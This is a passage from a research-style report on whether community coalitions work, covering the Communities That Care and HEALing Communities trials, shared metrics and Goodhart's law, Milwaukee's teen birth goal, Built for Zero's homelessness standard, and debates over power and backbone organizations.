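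By twelfth grade, only the effects on lifetime behavior remained. *Youth problem behaviors 8 years after implementing the communities that care* (2014) reports that students in coalition towns were 31 percent more likely never to have drunk alcohol, with a confidence interval from 9 to 58 percent. But they were just as likely to have used alcohol, tobacco or drugs in the past month or year, and the risk factors the towns had targeted were no lower.

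An invented example shows how a coalition could raise the number of teenagers who have never had a drink without lowering the number who drank in the past month. Of 100 twelfth graders in a control town, 20 have never had a drink, 30 have tried alcohol but did not drink in the past month, and 50 drank in the past month. In the coalition town, the numbers are 26, 24 and 50. The six extra abstainers would otherwise have tried alcohol without being regular drinkers by twelfth grade. If the real numbers followed this pattern, the coalitions' lasting effect was on the young people least likely to come to harm.

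At age 19 the benefits held mostly for males. Oesterle, Hawkins and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Communities That Care on males’ and females’ drug use*, found an overall effect on lifetime behavior among males but not among females or the full sample, although the full sample was still 16 percent more likely never to have committed a delinquent act. Oesterle, Kuklinski and colleagues (2018), in *Long-term effects of the Communities That Care trial on substance use*, again found effects in the full sample at age 21, plus additional effects on tobacco, marijuana and inhalants in males only. Since the program had ended years earlier, its effect is unlikely to have grown between 19 and 21. More likely, the true effect was small enough for the estimates to fall on either side of statistical significance.

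The 49 percent relative increase is also a small change in absolute terms, because few people reach 21 without trying alcohol, tobacco or marijuana. *Long-term Impacts and Benefit-Cost Analysis of the Communities That Care Prevention System* (2021) reports gains in lifetime abstinence of between 3.5 and 6.1 percentage points at age 23. Young adults from coalition towns were also 1.9 percentage points more likely to have finished a four-year college degree, but no less likely to have depression or anxiety.

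These small effects can still be worth the money, because the programs are cheap and reach every child in town. The same paper estimates a net benefit of $7,152 per participant, with an interval from $1,253 to $15,268. The Washington State Institute for Public Policy, whose figures Blueprints publishes, estimates a net benefit of $3,394 and an 87 percent chance that the benefits exceed the costs. The $7,152 estimate is based on lifetime abstinence from drugs and antisocial behavior, so it would be lower if most of the extra abstainers would otherwise have used drugs only occasionally.

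Rowhani-Rahbar and colleagues used the trial's data to study handgun carrying and found a similar pattern of fading. By the end of high school, 15.5 percent of students in coalition towns had carried a handgun at least once, compared with 20.7 percent in control towns. The gap was widest in grades 7 to 9, when the coalitions were running their programs, and narrowed afterward. This suggests that most effects on current behavior disappeared because the coalitions offered very little to students over 14.

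There are two reasons to be cautious about the headline results. First, the researchers also surveyed fresh samples of sixth, eighth and tenth graders in the same 24 towns and found no significant reductions in problem behavior at any grade. Those samples included newcomers who had missed the programs and lacked children who had moved away, which may have diluted a real effect. But if an approach promises change across a whole town, its effects should eventually appear in a survey of the whole town. Second, Hawkins, who led the trial, also co-developed the system it tested, Communities That Care. Blueprints has reviewed six studies of the system, and only this one meets its standards. Australian researchers designed a second randomized trial in 28 communities, with follow-up surveys planned for 2019 and 2021, according to its published *Trial protocol*.

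### HEALing Communities

The US National Institutes of Health launched the HEALing Communities Study in 2019 to cut opioid overdose deaths by 40 percent in three years. It spent $349 million in Kentucky, Massachusetts, New York and Ohio, according to WBUR's *Ambitious federal effort to curb overdoses shows no impact on deaths* (2024). Researchers randomly assigned 34 communities to start in January 2020 and 33 to wait until July 2022 as the control group.

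Samet (2025), one of the lead investigators, recounts in *The HEALing Communities Study* that coalitions already existed in Kentucky and Ohio, while New York and Massachusetts built new ones. Members came from health care, addiction services, the criminal legal system and community groups. Study staff gave each coalition a profile of its community and a dashboard of local data. In Ohio, *Understanding Data Use in Community Coalitions* describes a field team, often made up of local residents, that helped coalitions work with data and carry out their plans.

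Each coalition then chose from a menu of measures that earlier research had shown to work. *Implementation of mobile medical units for naloxone distribution and MOUD linkage* lists five categories, and every community had to pick at least one measure from each. One was handing out naloxone and teaching people to reverse overdoses with it. Three concerned methadone and buprenorphine, which treat opioid addiction: offering them in more places, connecting people to them, and keeping people on them. The fifth was safer prescribing of opioid painkillers. Average funding per community to carry out these plans ranged from $672,000 in New York to $1.72 million in Massachusetts.

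*Community-Based Cluster-Randomized Trial to Reduce Opioid Overdose Deaths* (Samet, El-Bassel and colleagues) reports 47.2 opioid overdose deaths per 100,000 adults in the coalition communities and 51.7 in the control communities from July 2021 to June 2022. The adjusted rate ratio was 0.91 (95 percent confidence interval 0.76 to 1.09, p = 0.30), meaning 9 percent fewer deaths in the coalition communities. The data are compatible with effects from 24 percent fewer deaths to 9 percent more.

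That result rules out the 40 percent target, which the researchers later conceded had been too ambitious, according to *Federal opioid trial falls short in reducing deaths* (Becker's Behavioral Health). It does not show that the coalitions had no effect. The researchers planned for a 99 percent chance of detecting a 40 percent reduction and an 83 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent one. Judging by the width of the confidence interval, a trial this precise would detect a true 9 percent reduction less than one time in five.

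The Social Intervention Group (2024), the Columbia University team behind the New York site, estimated that the coalitions averted 483 deaths. The raw death rates give the same figure. There were 2,220 deaths among 4.44 million people in the coalition communities and 2,297 among 3.77 million in the control communities. At the control communities' raw rate, the coalition communities would have had 2,703 deaths, 483 more than they did. But the raw rate doesn't account for state, urban-rural mix, or earlier death rates. The trial's adjusted rates imply about 200 fewer deaths, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

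### Why the deaths did not fall

Most of the measures started too late. Coalitions chose 806 and had carried out 615 by June 2022, but only 235 (38 percent of those carried out and 29 percent of those chosen) were in place when the counting began in July 2021. These figures are generous, because the researchers treated a measure as implemented once it had delivered a single service and did not consistently record how many people each one reached.

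The National Institute on Drug Abuse's statement *NIH-funded intervention did not impact opioid-related overdose death rates over evaluation period* (2024) attributes the lack of effect to the pandemic, the short timetable and the drug supply. The Covid-19 shutdown came two months after the study began and made it hard to work with hospitals and jails. After choosing their interventions, communities had 10 months to hire staff and change clinical routines before the evaluation period began. Meanwhile, fentanyl spread through the drug supply, increasingly mixed with cocaine and methamphetamine.

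The pandemic and fentanyl affected both groups, so a general rise in deaths cannot by itself explain the result. But they could have delayed the coalitions' work or made the same treatments less effective. Samet adds that control communities could use other Covid-era funds to fight overdoses, which would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

Using coalitions caused part of the delay. The coalitions had 18 months before the counting began, and they spent about eight of them organizing, studying data and choosing what to do. A state agency that bought naloxone and handed it out itself could have started sooner, though perhaps not in the right places.

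Later findings suggest that the coalitions did change services. Samet reports that coalition communities distributed 79 percent more naloxone than control communities. All of the increase came from community programs, which roughly doubled their distribution, while pharmacies gave out no more than before. States did not record naloxone uniformly, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *The HEALing Communities Study* (2025) also reports 15 percent fewer nonfatal overdoses and 37 percent fewer deaths involving both an opioid and a stimulant other than cocaine, such as methamphetamine.

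The 37 percent reduction is statistically significant, but it was one of several secondary outcomes and covers a small share of overdose deaths. *Communities That HEAL Intervention and Mortality Including Polysubstance Overdose Deaths* reports pre-trial rates for these deaths of 6.4 per 100,000 adults in coalition communities and 4.4 in control communities, compared with about 45 for all drug overdoses. Deaths from all drugs together did not differ significantly. The number of naloxone kits, a process metric, rose by four fifths without a clear change in the population outcome.

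### What separates the two trials

In both trials, coalitions used local data to choose from a list of proven measures, so the list alone can't explain the different results. But the measures differed in how hard they were to deliver well. A teacher can give a scripted drug-prevention course to a whole class, and an observer can check that the teacher is following the script. Starting patients on buprenorphine in an emergency room requires doctors, nurses and pharmacists to change how they work together.

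The Communities That Care coalitions also had more time than the HEALing communities. Their towns had been running programs for almost three school years by the eighth-grade survey, while the HEALing communities' measurement year ended 22 months after they chose their measures. After 20 months of programs in the Communities That Care towns, delinquency was the only behavior for which Blueprints records a difference.

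The problems also changed at different speeds. The reasons 13-year-olds in small towns start drinking changed little between 2003 and 2008, while the overdose problem, like the risks of advanced AI, kept changing as the coalitions were still deciding what to do about it.

Finally, coalition members had more control over teenage drinking than over overdose deaths. A school superintendent can decide what every sixth grader in town learns. *Community mobilisation approaches to preventing adolescent multiple risk behaviour* notes that small towns with clear boundaries make it easier to focus on a defined set of schools and to tell whether a program worked. No member of a HEALing coalition controlled the drug supply, and many people at risk had little contact with any organization in the coalition. Overdose deaths are also rare, which makes an effect harder to detect. About 50 adults in 100,000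 died of an opioid overdose in the measurement year, while 9 in 100 eighth graders in the control towns had recently binged on alcohol.

The two trials differ in all these ways, so we can't tell from them which difference mattered most. The late start has the most direct evidence, since fewer than a third of the planned measures were in place when the counting began.

### Does the coalition itself add anything?

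Neither trial isolated the effect of the coalition. In the Communities That Care trial, the 12 intervention towns received a coalition, training, technical help and money for programs, and the control towns received none of these, so the difference between them is the effect of the whole package. A school district that bought the same programs on its own might have done just as well. To find out, researchers would need a third group of towns that got the programs and the money without the coalition.

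Studies with that design are rare. *Community coalition-driven interventions to reduce health disparities* (Anderson, Adeney and colleagues, 2015), a systematic review published by Cochrane, covered 58 studies of coalitions serving racial and ethnic minority communities. In 48 of them, the comparison group got no intervention. Two thirds of the studies were not randomized, and the reviewers rated none as having a low risk of bias.

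Results varied with what the coalitions did. When they tried to change a whole community, for instance through housing, green space or neighborhood safety, health improved little or not at all. Changes to health and social services brought small benefits. People's behavior improved moderately when trained local residents visited them and helped them look after their health, or when professionals led classes. The reviewers rated the certainty of all this evidence as low or very low. They concluded that an answer on whether a coalition adds anything to these activities "remains unattainable", partly because the studies described the coalitions in so little detail.

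The best argument for the coalition is that it gets towns to adopt programs they otherwise would not. Rowhani-Rahbar and colleagues note that towns without Communities That Care ran fewer tested programs and reached fewer children. According to Blueprints, leaders in the coalition towns reported more collaboration across sectors than leaders in the control towns. They were also still relying more on prevention research a year and a half after the study's funding ended. This is good evidence that coalitions change how towns choose programs, but weaker evidence that towns need a coalition to make that change, because nobody offered the control towns the same money and advice in another form.

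A newer review, *The Impact of Place-Based Approaches Addressing Mental Health and Substance Use*, examines how Communities That Care and similar schemes affect adolescents. Four of its six studies of lifetime drinking found a benefit, which lasted four to eight years but shrank over time. Evidence on current drug use was mixed. One study of Communities That Care outside the 24-town trial found 15 percent lower past-month marijuana use after eight years. PROSPER, a similar system that links schools with university staff, produced a reduction of about the same size, but it had disappeared after six and a half years. Two other studies, including the 24-town trial, found no effect on current drug use at any age.

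The reviewers did not have enough data to link the results on current use to any feature of a coalition's design, including shared data. Both American trials gave every coalition local figures, so neither compared coalitions with and without them.

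## Do shared metrics help a coalition or distort its work?

None of the main studies of coalitions tested shared metrics on their own, so the separate effect of metrics is unknown. The evidence suggests that metrics help most when members can use them to decide what to do next. They do harm when people report the numbers used to judge them.

A common metric could help a coalition in four ways. It can set a goal that members commit to in public. It can let members compare their results and ask why some do better. It can show which activities work, so members can learn and adjust. And it can help direct money to the places or programs that need it most.

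### Measurement in the two main studies

Many coalitions never get shared measurement working. Stachowiak and colleagues found that nine of their 25 sites had a mature system, meaning agreed indicators, a reliable way to collect them and results that members could act on. Nineteen had a mature backbone. Of the eight sites the researchers visited, the three with mature measurement systems had all built their own: an annual school survey, a university partnership that tracked environmental indicators, and a database that linked agencies. The other five relied mainly on public statistics and struggled to get timely and relevant figures.

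The three sites where the coalition's contribution was clearest used data more consistently than the other five. But no site directly linked data-related changes in its institutions to a better population outcome. Across all 25 sites, mature measurement was associated with more use of data, and mature common agendas were associated with new policies and changed practices.

All five sites without a population-level change had trouble measuring their impact. Poor measurement may have held them back, but it may also have hidden any progress they made. One of the five had changed many institutions and believed that its indicators were not sensitive enough to detect the results. Two others had no way to collect valid data.

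The four successful Northwestern coalitions that combined learning with coordinated services relied on detailed data for both. The Network for Nonprofit and Social Impact advises coalitions to agree on metrics at the start, expect arguments about the results and break the figures down by subgroup. Four cases are limited evidence for this advice, and producing data is not enough to make a coalition succeed. Every coalition in the collective impact half had a baseline data report, and that half did worse.

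### Fixing a goal: teen births in Milwaukee

In 2008 Milwaukee's leaders set a public goal of cutting the birth rate among girls aged 15 to 17 by 46 percent, to 30 births per 1,000, by 2015. They had projected that the rate would fall only to 35.9 by then if the earlier trend continued. The local United Way led the coalition, which reported the rate every year. Stachowiak and colleagues found that the goal strengthened partners' commitment and made it politically easier to expand sex education and access to contraception.

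Milwaukee's teen birth rate fell from 52.0 in 2006 to 25.7 in 2012, meeting the city's goal three years early (WUWM, *Milwaukee Exceeds Goal for Reducing Teen Pregnancy*, 2013). By 2015 it was 18.1 (United Way of Greater Milwaukee and Waukesha County, *Mayor Barrett Releases 2015 Teen Birth Rate Data*, 2016).

Even this simple indicator has several baselines. A 46 percent cut to reach 30 implies a starting rate of about 55, but a fall from 52.0 to 30 is only 42 percent. County Health Rankings' *Milwaukee Initiative Reduces Teen Births by 59%* (2014) starts from a 2008 rate of 62.9, which does not fit WUWM's account of a steady fall from 52.0.

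Teen births were also falling across the country. The national rate for the same ages was 21.7 in 2007, according to *QuickStats* (2019), and 9.9 in 2015, according to Hamilton and Mathews (2016), in *Continued Declines in Teen Births in the United States, 2015*. If Milwaukee's rate had fallen in the same proportion, it would have reached

52.0 × (9.9 / 21.7) = 23.7 births per 1,000.

So Milwaukee would have met its 2015 goal if its teen birth rate had fallen only as fast as the country's. The actual rate was 5.6 points lower than the rate estimated from the national trend, which leaves about a sixth of the total fall to be explained by the coalition and other local factors. That gap is about as large as the drop in a single year, from 23.9 in 2014 to 18.1 in 2015, according to WPR's *Milwaukee’s Teen Birth Rate Drops To Historic Low*.

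Local research supports the same conclusion. *Trends and progress in reducing teen birth rates* (Ngui, Greer and colleagues, 2016) found that Milwaukee's rate fell significantly below its earlier trend after the city set the goal, but the study had no comparison city. *The persisting challenge of racial/ethnic disparities in reducing teen births* (Bridgewater and Greer, 2016) compared Milwaukee with other cities and concluded that its rates "were not unique". The goal seems to have united the partners, but the evidence that it lowered births is weak.

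Ngui and colleagues also found that the gap between white teenagers and Black and Hispanic teenagers had widened, while the city's health commissioner said in 2016 that it was closing. Both can be right, depending on how the gap is measured. Between 2014 and 2015, the Black rate fell from 27 to 22.3 and the white rate from 9.8 to 6.7, so the difference shrank from 17.2 to 15.6 points but the ratio grew from 2.8 to 3.3. The coalition had by then added separate goals for Black and Hispanic girls, with rates below 15 and 11.9 by 2023, according to Milwaukee Independent's *Teen pregnancy prevention initiative helping reduce teen births*.

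### Comparing members: England's teenage pregnancy strategy

England's ten-year strategy to reduce teenage pregnancy, which began in 1999, tracked one indicator in every local area, the rate of conceptions among girls under 18. By 2005 the national rate had fallen 11 percent, but local results ranged from a 42 percent fall to a 43 percent rise, according to *Implementing the United Kingdom’s ten-year teenage pregnancy strategy for England (1999-2010)*. Officials and outside experts then spent two or three days in each of six areas, three where the rate had fallen and three matched areas where it had risen.

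The areas with larger reductions were carrying out most or all of the strategy, with every relevant agency involved and strong senior leaders. The government used these findings to write more prescriptive guidance and gave local areas detailed data analysis. Without a common indicator, it could not have known which areas to compare.

The comparison still has weaknesses. Chance produces some of the extreme results in small areas, and visitors who already know which areas did well are likely to see good leadership there.

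### Learning what works: the by-name list

Built for Zero, a program of the American nonprofit Community Solutions, grew out of the 100,000 Homes Campaign. Between 2010 and 2014, the campaign's 186 communities met its target by finding housing for 105,580 people, but none of the communities ended homelessness. The number of people housed is a process metric, and it can rise while homelessness stays the same, because other people keep losing their homes.

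Since 2015 Built for Zero communities have each kept a by-name list, a regularly updated record of every homeless person in the area or in a target group such as veterans. It shows local agencies who is homeless now, who has arrived and who has found housing. In Fremont County, Colorado, the agencies met every week to discuss what each veteran on the list needed. They realized that nobody had the job of quickly finding homes for veterans, so the housing authority created a paid position, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Helping Communities End Homelessness*. The county reached Built for Zero's milestone for veterans, "functional zero", in February 2021.

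A community can reach functional zero while some people are still homeless. For veterans, it means that fewer are homeless than the community normally houses in a month, with a minimum threshold of three. For chronic homelessness, meaning long-term homelessness among people with disabilities, the limit is three people or 0.1 percent of everyone found in the area's one-night homeless count. Community Solutions' *November 2022 Built for Zero Progress Report* (2022) gives these formulas. The 0.1 percent rule allows more than three people only where the one-night count exceeds 3,000, so the chronic standard is much stricter than the veteran standard.

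The veteran standard measures how quickly a community rehouses people. When the number of homeless veterans is steady,

average time homeless = number homeless / number who leave homelessness each month.

A city that houses 10 veterans a month and has 9 on its list meets the standard, with an average wait of just under a month. If it housed 40 a month and had 39 on its list, it would still meet the standard with about the same wait, even though four times as many veterans would be losing their homes.

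The main criticism is that the word "zero" misleads the public. Community Solutions replies in its *Media Kit* that a good health care system does not prevent all illness but makes sure people are treated before an illness becomes a crisis. This is a fair defense of the standard but a weaker defense of calling it "zero". The milestone also covers one group at a time. A city could announce functional zero for chronic homelessness even though chronically homeless people make up less than 20 percent of a community's homeless population, according to Community Solutions' *Do communities in Built for Zero only focus on veteran or chronic homelessness*.

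The results are modest for the program's size. The MacArthur Foundation's *A Bold Goal* counts 15 communities, out of more than 140, that reached the milestone for at least one group. Community Solutions also reports that Built for Zero communities have housed over 165,000 people and that 43 have reduced homelessness for at least one group. Metro Denver and Detroit cut veteran homelessness by over 30 percent between 2020 and 2022, compared with a national fall of about 11 percent in the federal count. These declines are encouraging, but they come from two selected cases, and communities volunteer for the program.

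Governments continue to adopt these methods. In October 2026, Minnesota's governor announced that the state had reached functional zero for veterans (Kelley, *Veteran homelessness in Minnesota reaches 'functional zero'*, 2026). The same month, Seattle adopted Community Solutions' framework after a pilot placed 70 of 80 people in shelter or housing (Seattle Office of the Mayor, *A Commitment to Common Sense*, 2026). Community Solutions now labels the standard's definitions for each group a "historical reference" on its *Functional Zero* page.

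### Directing money

Shared data helps coalitions raise money and direct resources. Home For Good in Los Angeles used its figures to show how long ending homelessness would take at the current pace, and Stachowiak and colleagues credit this with helping to pass two ballot measures. In Colorado, the coalition against prescription drug abuse used data to decide where to send naloxone.

It is harder to show that money directed this way improves outcomes. *Changes in conceptions in women younger than 18 years* (Wellings, Palmer and colleagues, 2016) tested this for England's strategy by comparing local spending with changes in local conception rates. Rates fell more where the government had spent more. But it had spent more in areas that started with higher rates, which had further to fall, and the researchers could only partly adjust for these differences.

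### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Two well-known laws predict that metrics will become less reliable once people base decisions on them. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, argued in the 1970s that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the work it was meant to monitor. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down when governments use them for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but people now usually state his law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

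Goodhart's law can apply even when everyone is honest. Suppose that children who know more letters at age five become better readers, mostly because their parents read to them. A coalition makes letter knowledge its target, and preschools drill the alphabet. Scores rise, but reading at age nine barely changes, because the drills don't give children what being read to does. Campbell's law also covers cheating.

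Hospitals in the US veterans' health system shared a target of seeing new patients within 14 days, and the results counted toward managers' bonuses and raises. In 2014 the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general checked the wait times of 226 patients at the Phoenix hospital. The hospital's data showed an average wait of 24 days for a first primary care appointment, but the true average was 115 days. Much of the difference arose because staff created appointments long after patients asked for them, and the recorded wait left out that delay. Another 1,700 veterans were waiting for care but were not on the official waiting list.

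These hospitals belonged to one organization that could reward and punish its managers. A coalition usually can't reward or punish its members, but its funders can, especially where they judge progress by the coalition's own report card, as in Cincinnati. Members worried about losing a grant have a reason to make their numbers look good.

### Costs that involve no cheating

Reporting takes time that small organizations may not have. If each funder keeps its own forms, a shared metric adds one more form instead of replacing several. Two of the five sites without a population change had to spend significant time building data systems, and others told Stachowiak and colleagues that they lacked the staff to use the data they had.

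Many indicators also move too slowly to guide the work. Seven of the eight visited sites tracked only outcomes, and five of those seven tracked only long-term ones. These sites could see whether things were improving but not which activities were responsible. Milwaukee released its 2015 birth rate in October 2016, too late to help a school judge whether that year's lessons had worked. Yearly figures can mislead too. In 2014 the city had fewer teen births than the year before, but Milwaukee NNS reported a higher rate because the number of teenage girls had fallen faster.

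A third problem is that coalitions can neglect whatever the metric leaves out. Milwaukee's target covered girls aged 15 to 17. Nationally, the birth rate at ages 18 and 19 was 40.7 per 1,000 in 2015, about four times the rate at ages 15 to 17. At those rates, if there are equal numbers of girls at each age, nearly three quarters of births to women aged 15 to 19 fall outside a target like Milwaukee's. The coalition may have had good reasons to focus on younger girls, but its headline figure did not measure births at ages 18 and 19.

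### Learning instead of punishment

Defenders of shared measurement reply that rewards and penalties cause the distortion, and that coalitions should use data for learning, because people have no reason to fake numbers if nobody is penalized for bad ones. The collective impact movement's 2016 principles of practice tell coalitions to "use data to continuously learn, adapt, and improve".

The evidence partly supports this. Fremont County's list was useful because it led to a weekly conversation about what to do next, while many systems built for accountability produced figures that could not guide daily work. But learning and accountability are hard to separate. All the visited sites with mature measurement had a strong accountability focus. The three homelessness coalitions in the study were among the best at using data to change practice, and they also used it to judge progress. In England,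 the government followed its learning visits with close ministerial scrutiny of some areas, so we cannot tell from the later results which of the two helped.

Removing pressure can also do harm. Wales stopped publishing school league tables in 2001, while England continued. Simon Burgess, Deborah Wilson and Jack Worth compared the two countries in 2013 and found that schools in Wales became less effective as a result, except those that had ranked in the top quarter. Schools are not coalitions, but this is a more direct test than any coalition study offers, and it suggests that public comparison can improve performance as well as distort it.

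A promise not to punish members for poor numbers also holds only if the funders and politicians who can see those numbers honor it, and some sites in the 2018 study reported mistrust between partners over sharing data. It is safer to have someone other than the members record the figures. Milwaukee's rate came from official birth records, which no school or clinic in the coalition could edit. Local agencies compile by-name lists themselves and also want to announce functional zero, so their count needs an outside check.

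## Who holds power in a coalition, and what does the backbone organization do?

An outside body can count homeless people or teenage births, but someone has to decide what the coalition works on, who comes to its meetings and where its money goes. In collective impact, the heads of large institutions and the backbone staff who prepare their meetings make most of those decisions. Critics have attacked this arrangement since 2012. Good evidence supports their complaint that the people a coalition serves rarely have much say in it, but there is much less evidence that coalitions achieve less as a result.

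### Carson's complaint about funders

Emmett Carson criticized collective impact from a funder's perspective, as head of the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. In *Rethinking Collective Impact* (HuffPost, August 2012), he argued that enthusiasm for the model had run ahead of the evidence. Kania and Kramer had admitted that the evidence was limited, yet they suggested that their approach could solve society's most serious problems with the money already available. Carson compared this to offering patients an untested treatment. He added that Strive's count of 34 improving indicators out of 53 did not show whether the most important ones had improved.

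Carson also argued that foundations had more power in the model than its promoters acknowledged. Funders were supposed to provide long-term funding and let others set the direction, but the 2011 article also praised them for getting organizations to act together, citing Duke Energy, which asked grant applicants whether they belonged to Strive. Carson asked whether nonprofits kept attending meetings for years because they might lose their grants if they left. When another foundation took an interest in education, nearly every major education leader encouraged it to join Strive too. Carson wondered what new ideas it might have funded if it had stayed out.

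FSG, Kania and Kramer's firm, answered within days with *Response to ‘Rethinking Collective Impact’*. Emily Gorin Malenfant, writing for Kania and Kramer as well as herself, agreed that the model was no cure-all and that some efforts would fail. She denied that funders give up control, explaining that they often bring the group together and sit on its governing bodies. That should reassure a foundation worried about losing influence, but it also supports Carson's point that foundations have a great deal of it. Malenfant thought the chance to see measurable progress was enough to keep members involved, but she gave no evidence on how many would stay if their grants did not depend on staying.

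Carson had also asked how one coalition could include both a group that promotes sexual abstinence and one that promotes birth control. Malenfant replied that a coalition against teenage pregnancy would probably use both approaches, and that any that failed on the agreed measures would tend to be dropped. This is reasonable if every member had a real say in choosing the measures, but if the largest funders chose them, those funders also chose which members would eventually lose support.

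### Wolff's ten points

Tom Wolff, a consultant who worked with hundreds of coalitions over almost 40 years, wrote the most detailed critique, *Ten Places Where Collective Impact Gets It Wrong* (2016). His ten points overlap, and most concern who sets the agenda, whether coalitions seek political change, what Kania and Kramer failed to learn from earlier work, and the backbone organization.

Wolff mainly objects that the model never requires a coalition to involve the people most affected by the problem. The 2012 follow-up article calls for "CEO-level" leaders from different sectors. Wolff argues that such leaders don't know the problem firsthand, so they choose solutions that don't fit, and that they often have an interest in keeping things as they are. He cites Fighting Back, a program against drug abuse that the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation started in 1989. It required each coalition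 to include the mayor, the police chief and the school superintendent. According to Wolff, such coalitions became more effective once they brought in the wider community and young people themselves.

The randomized trial of Communities That Care shows that a coalition can start with the heads of institutions and still do some good. The same three officials had to agree before a town could take part, and the coalitions kept some children from starting to drink and smoke. The officials' support cannot explain the difference between the coalition towns and the control towns, since officials in both had agreed.

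Wolff argues that the five conditions leave out policy change. He writes that anti-smoking coalitions succeeded when they moved beyond lessons for teenagers and won rules on smoking in restaurants, schools and workplaces. He also describes health coalitions in Boston that had to analyze the root causes of racial gaps in health, which led them to housing, income and racism. He suspects that funders like collective impact partly because a coalition that avoids advocacy is safer to fund.

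The record of coalitions supports only part of Wolff's complaint. Of the 25 sites that Stachowiak and colleagues studied, 15 had helped change a policy. The Connecticut Juvenile Justice Alliance, for example, influenced state rules on which young people can be detained. So coalitions that use the model can seek political change, even though the 2011 article did not ask them to. But the researchers also found that none of the 25 had systematically tackled the root causes of inequality, which supports the more radical part of Wolff's complaint.

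Wolff's third set of criticisms is about evidence. The 2011 article drew on a handful of successful coalitions that Kania and Kramer had observed but not helped to build, and it cited almost none of the existing research. Public health researchers, psychologists and community organizers had already studied coalitions for decades, and a free online manual, the Community Tool Box, has more than 7,000 pages of advice. Wolff thinks it is wrong to call a few case examples "research", and he doubts that any five conditions could suit every community. The Northwestern study later supported that doubt, since seven of its eight successes did not follow the model. But Wolff acknowledges that he too generalizes from the coalitions he has worked with, so his own claims about what works also lack a comparison group.

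In 2017 Wolff and nine co-authors proposed an alternative, *Collaborating for Equity and Justice*, in Nonprofit Quarterly. It calls on coalitions to confront economic injustice and structural racism openly, organize residents and build their leadership, aim for changes in policy and institutions, and use existing research. It also calls for residents to have equal power over the agenda and the money, rather than only being consulted.

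### The model's redefinition around equity

The model's promoters accepted much of this criticism. In 2016 they added eight principles of practice to the five conditions, including that coalitions should include community members and give priority to equity. In *Centering Equity in Collective Impact* (2022), Kania, Kramer and colleagues then changed the definition. The 2011 version described a commitment by "a group of important actors from different sectors". The new one describes a network of community members, organizations and institutions who advance equity by learning together and aligning their actions. Kania and colleagues also urge coalitions to shift power among their members and to act with the community. They see the failure to make equity central as the biggest reason collective impact efforts have fallen short.

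That last claim is causal, and goes beyond the moral case for equity. People may have a right to a say in decisions that affect them whether or not this improves graduation rates. But if neglecting equity is the main reason coalitions fall short, coalitions that include affected people and commit to equity should get better results.

### Does including affected people improve results?

Stachowiak and colleagues rated all 25 of their sites on whether people with direct experience of the problem were among the leaders, whether those people had real power, and whether they got practical help such as translation, childcare or convenient meeting times. Only two sites were rated strong, and both used community organizing. At Promesa Boyle Heights, in a mostly Hispanic neighborhood of Los Angeles, residents often made up more than half of attendees at every level, from general assemblies to hiring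 committees. The coalition trained residents as leaders and provided free childcare. At ARISE, which serves Alaska Native and Native American students in Anchorage, parents chaired planning meetings and set their agendas. Both sites still found it hard to involve young people.

At most other sites, agency heads, business people and funders held the leadership roles. One coalition with a strong commitment to equity held its meetings in English, although most of the people it served did not speak English. A participant described a room full of "people in suits" who would intimidate the community. A parent who tried to attend could not follow the discussion.

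The researchers visited eight sites chosen for their good results, and credited the coalition with contributing to better outcomes at all eight, though none was strong on inclusion. That counts against Wolff's prediction that coalitions without grassroots voices are very likely to miss what people need. But the sample left out failed coalitions, many of which may have lacked local knowledge. An average can also improve unevenly. In Milwaukee, Black and white teenage birth rates both fell, but the ratio between them grew.

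The link between commitment to equity and results for disadvantaged groups is just as uncertain. The researchers judged seven sites to have a moderate or strong commitment, based on the sites' stated aims, targeting and inclusion of affected people. Five of those seven achieved population changes that favored disadvantaged groups, as did four of the eight sites with no equity approach. If one fewer site in the first group and one more in the second had achieved such changes, the sites without an equity approach would have had the higher success rate.

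Those four sites succeeded because they had chosen a problem that mostly affects disadvantaged people, either homelessness or a lack of jobs in a declining coal region. SOAR, in eastern Kentucky, placed more than 1,000 displaced coal workers in new jobs. Other changes at these sites included removing criminal background checks from housing applications and using a common assessment to identify the people at greatest risk. *Equity and Empowerment in Education Networks*, by Shumate, Wang and colleagues, distinguishes two approaches that help explain this result. A coalition can involve the affected community in its decisions, or it can change the institutions that treat people unfairly. The four sites did something like the second without the first. Stachowiak and colleagues would still not call them strong on equity, because their definition of equity includes a shift of power to the people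 affected.

Across the 25 sites, commitment to equity correlated with changes in institutions, which in turn correlated with changes in the population. Commitment had no significant direct link to changes in the population. The researchers infer that equity work removes barriers first and that results follow. This is plausible, but the evidence has two problems. The first correlation is partly true by definition, because the researchers counted institutional changes meant to increase equity, and sites committed to equity will naturally make more of those. The lack of a significant direct link is also weak evidence that none exists. With 25 sites, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant, and a study this small would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about seven times in ten.

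So the evidence favors defining the problem narrowly enough that any progress benefits the people in greatest need. It does not show that failing to center equity is what holds coalitions back.

### What backbone staff do all day

Backbone staff spend much of their time on meetings. In New Britain, Connecticut, they attend every workgroup meeting, track the work, help the chairs write agendas and meet with partners between meetings. At Home For Good in Los Angeles, they also call partners informally and help with campaigns and press releases. Planning can take much longer. The backbone of Vermont Farm to Plate supported eight regional food summits, six focus groups and six work sessions with industry leaders to produce one strategic plan, which more than 350 organizations now carry out.

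The backbone organization's work gives its staff influence even when they have no vote. In Mission: Graduate, an education coalition in New Mexico, a council of senior leaders has formal authority over decisions. The backbone staff bring the council research and recommend a strategy, which the council comments on and approves. A council that meets a few times a year will find it hard to reject options that full-time staff have spent months preparing.

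Wolff welcomes paid staff but thinks collective impact gives them too much to do. He argues that a coalition inevitably becomes top-down when one body handles strategy, data, communications, outreach and fundraising. He wants the backbone to develop leaders among the members instead. Stachowiak and colleagues similarly found that the strongest backbones built networks and did not take over the leadership.

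Vermont's coalition made that change because its backbone staff were giving so much direct help that they had little time for anything else. It trained its workgroup chairs, signed contracts with them, and paid them stipends to run meetings and check that members did what they had promised. Alignment Nashville, which works with the city's schools, gives each team two chairs, one from the school district and one from the community. Arrangements like these also protect a coalition when people leave. Several sites reported that work stalled after a key leader left.

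### How good is the evidence for backbones?

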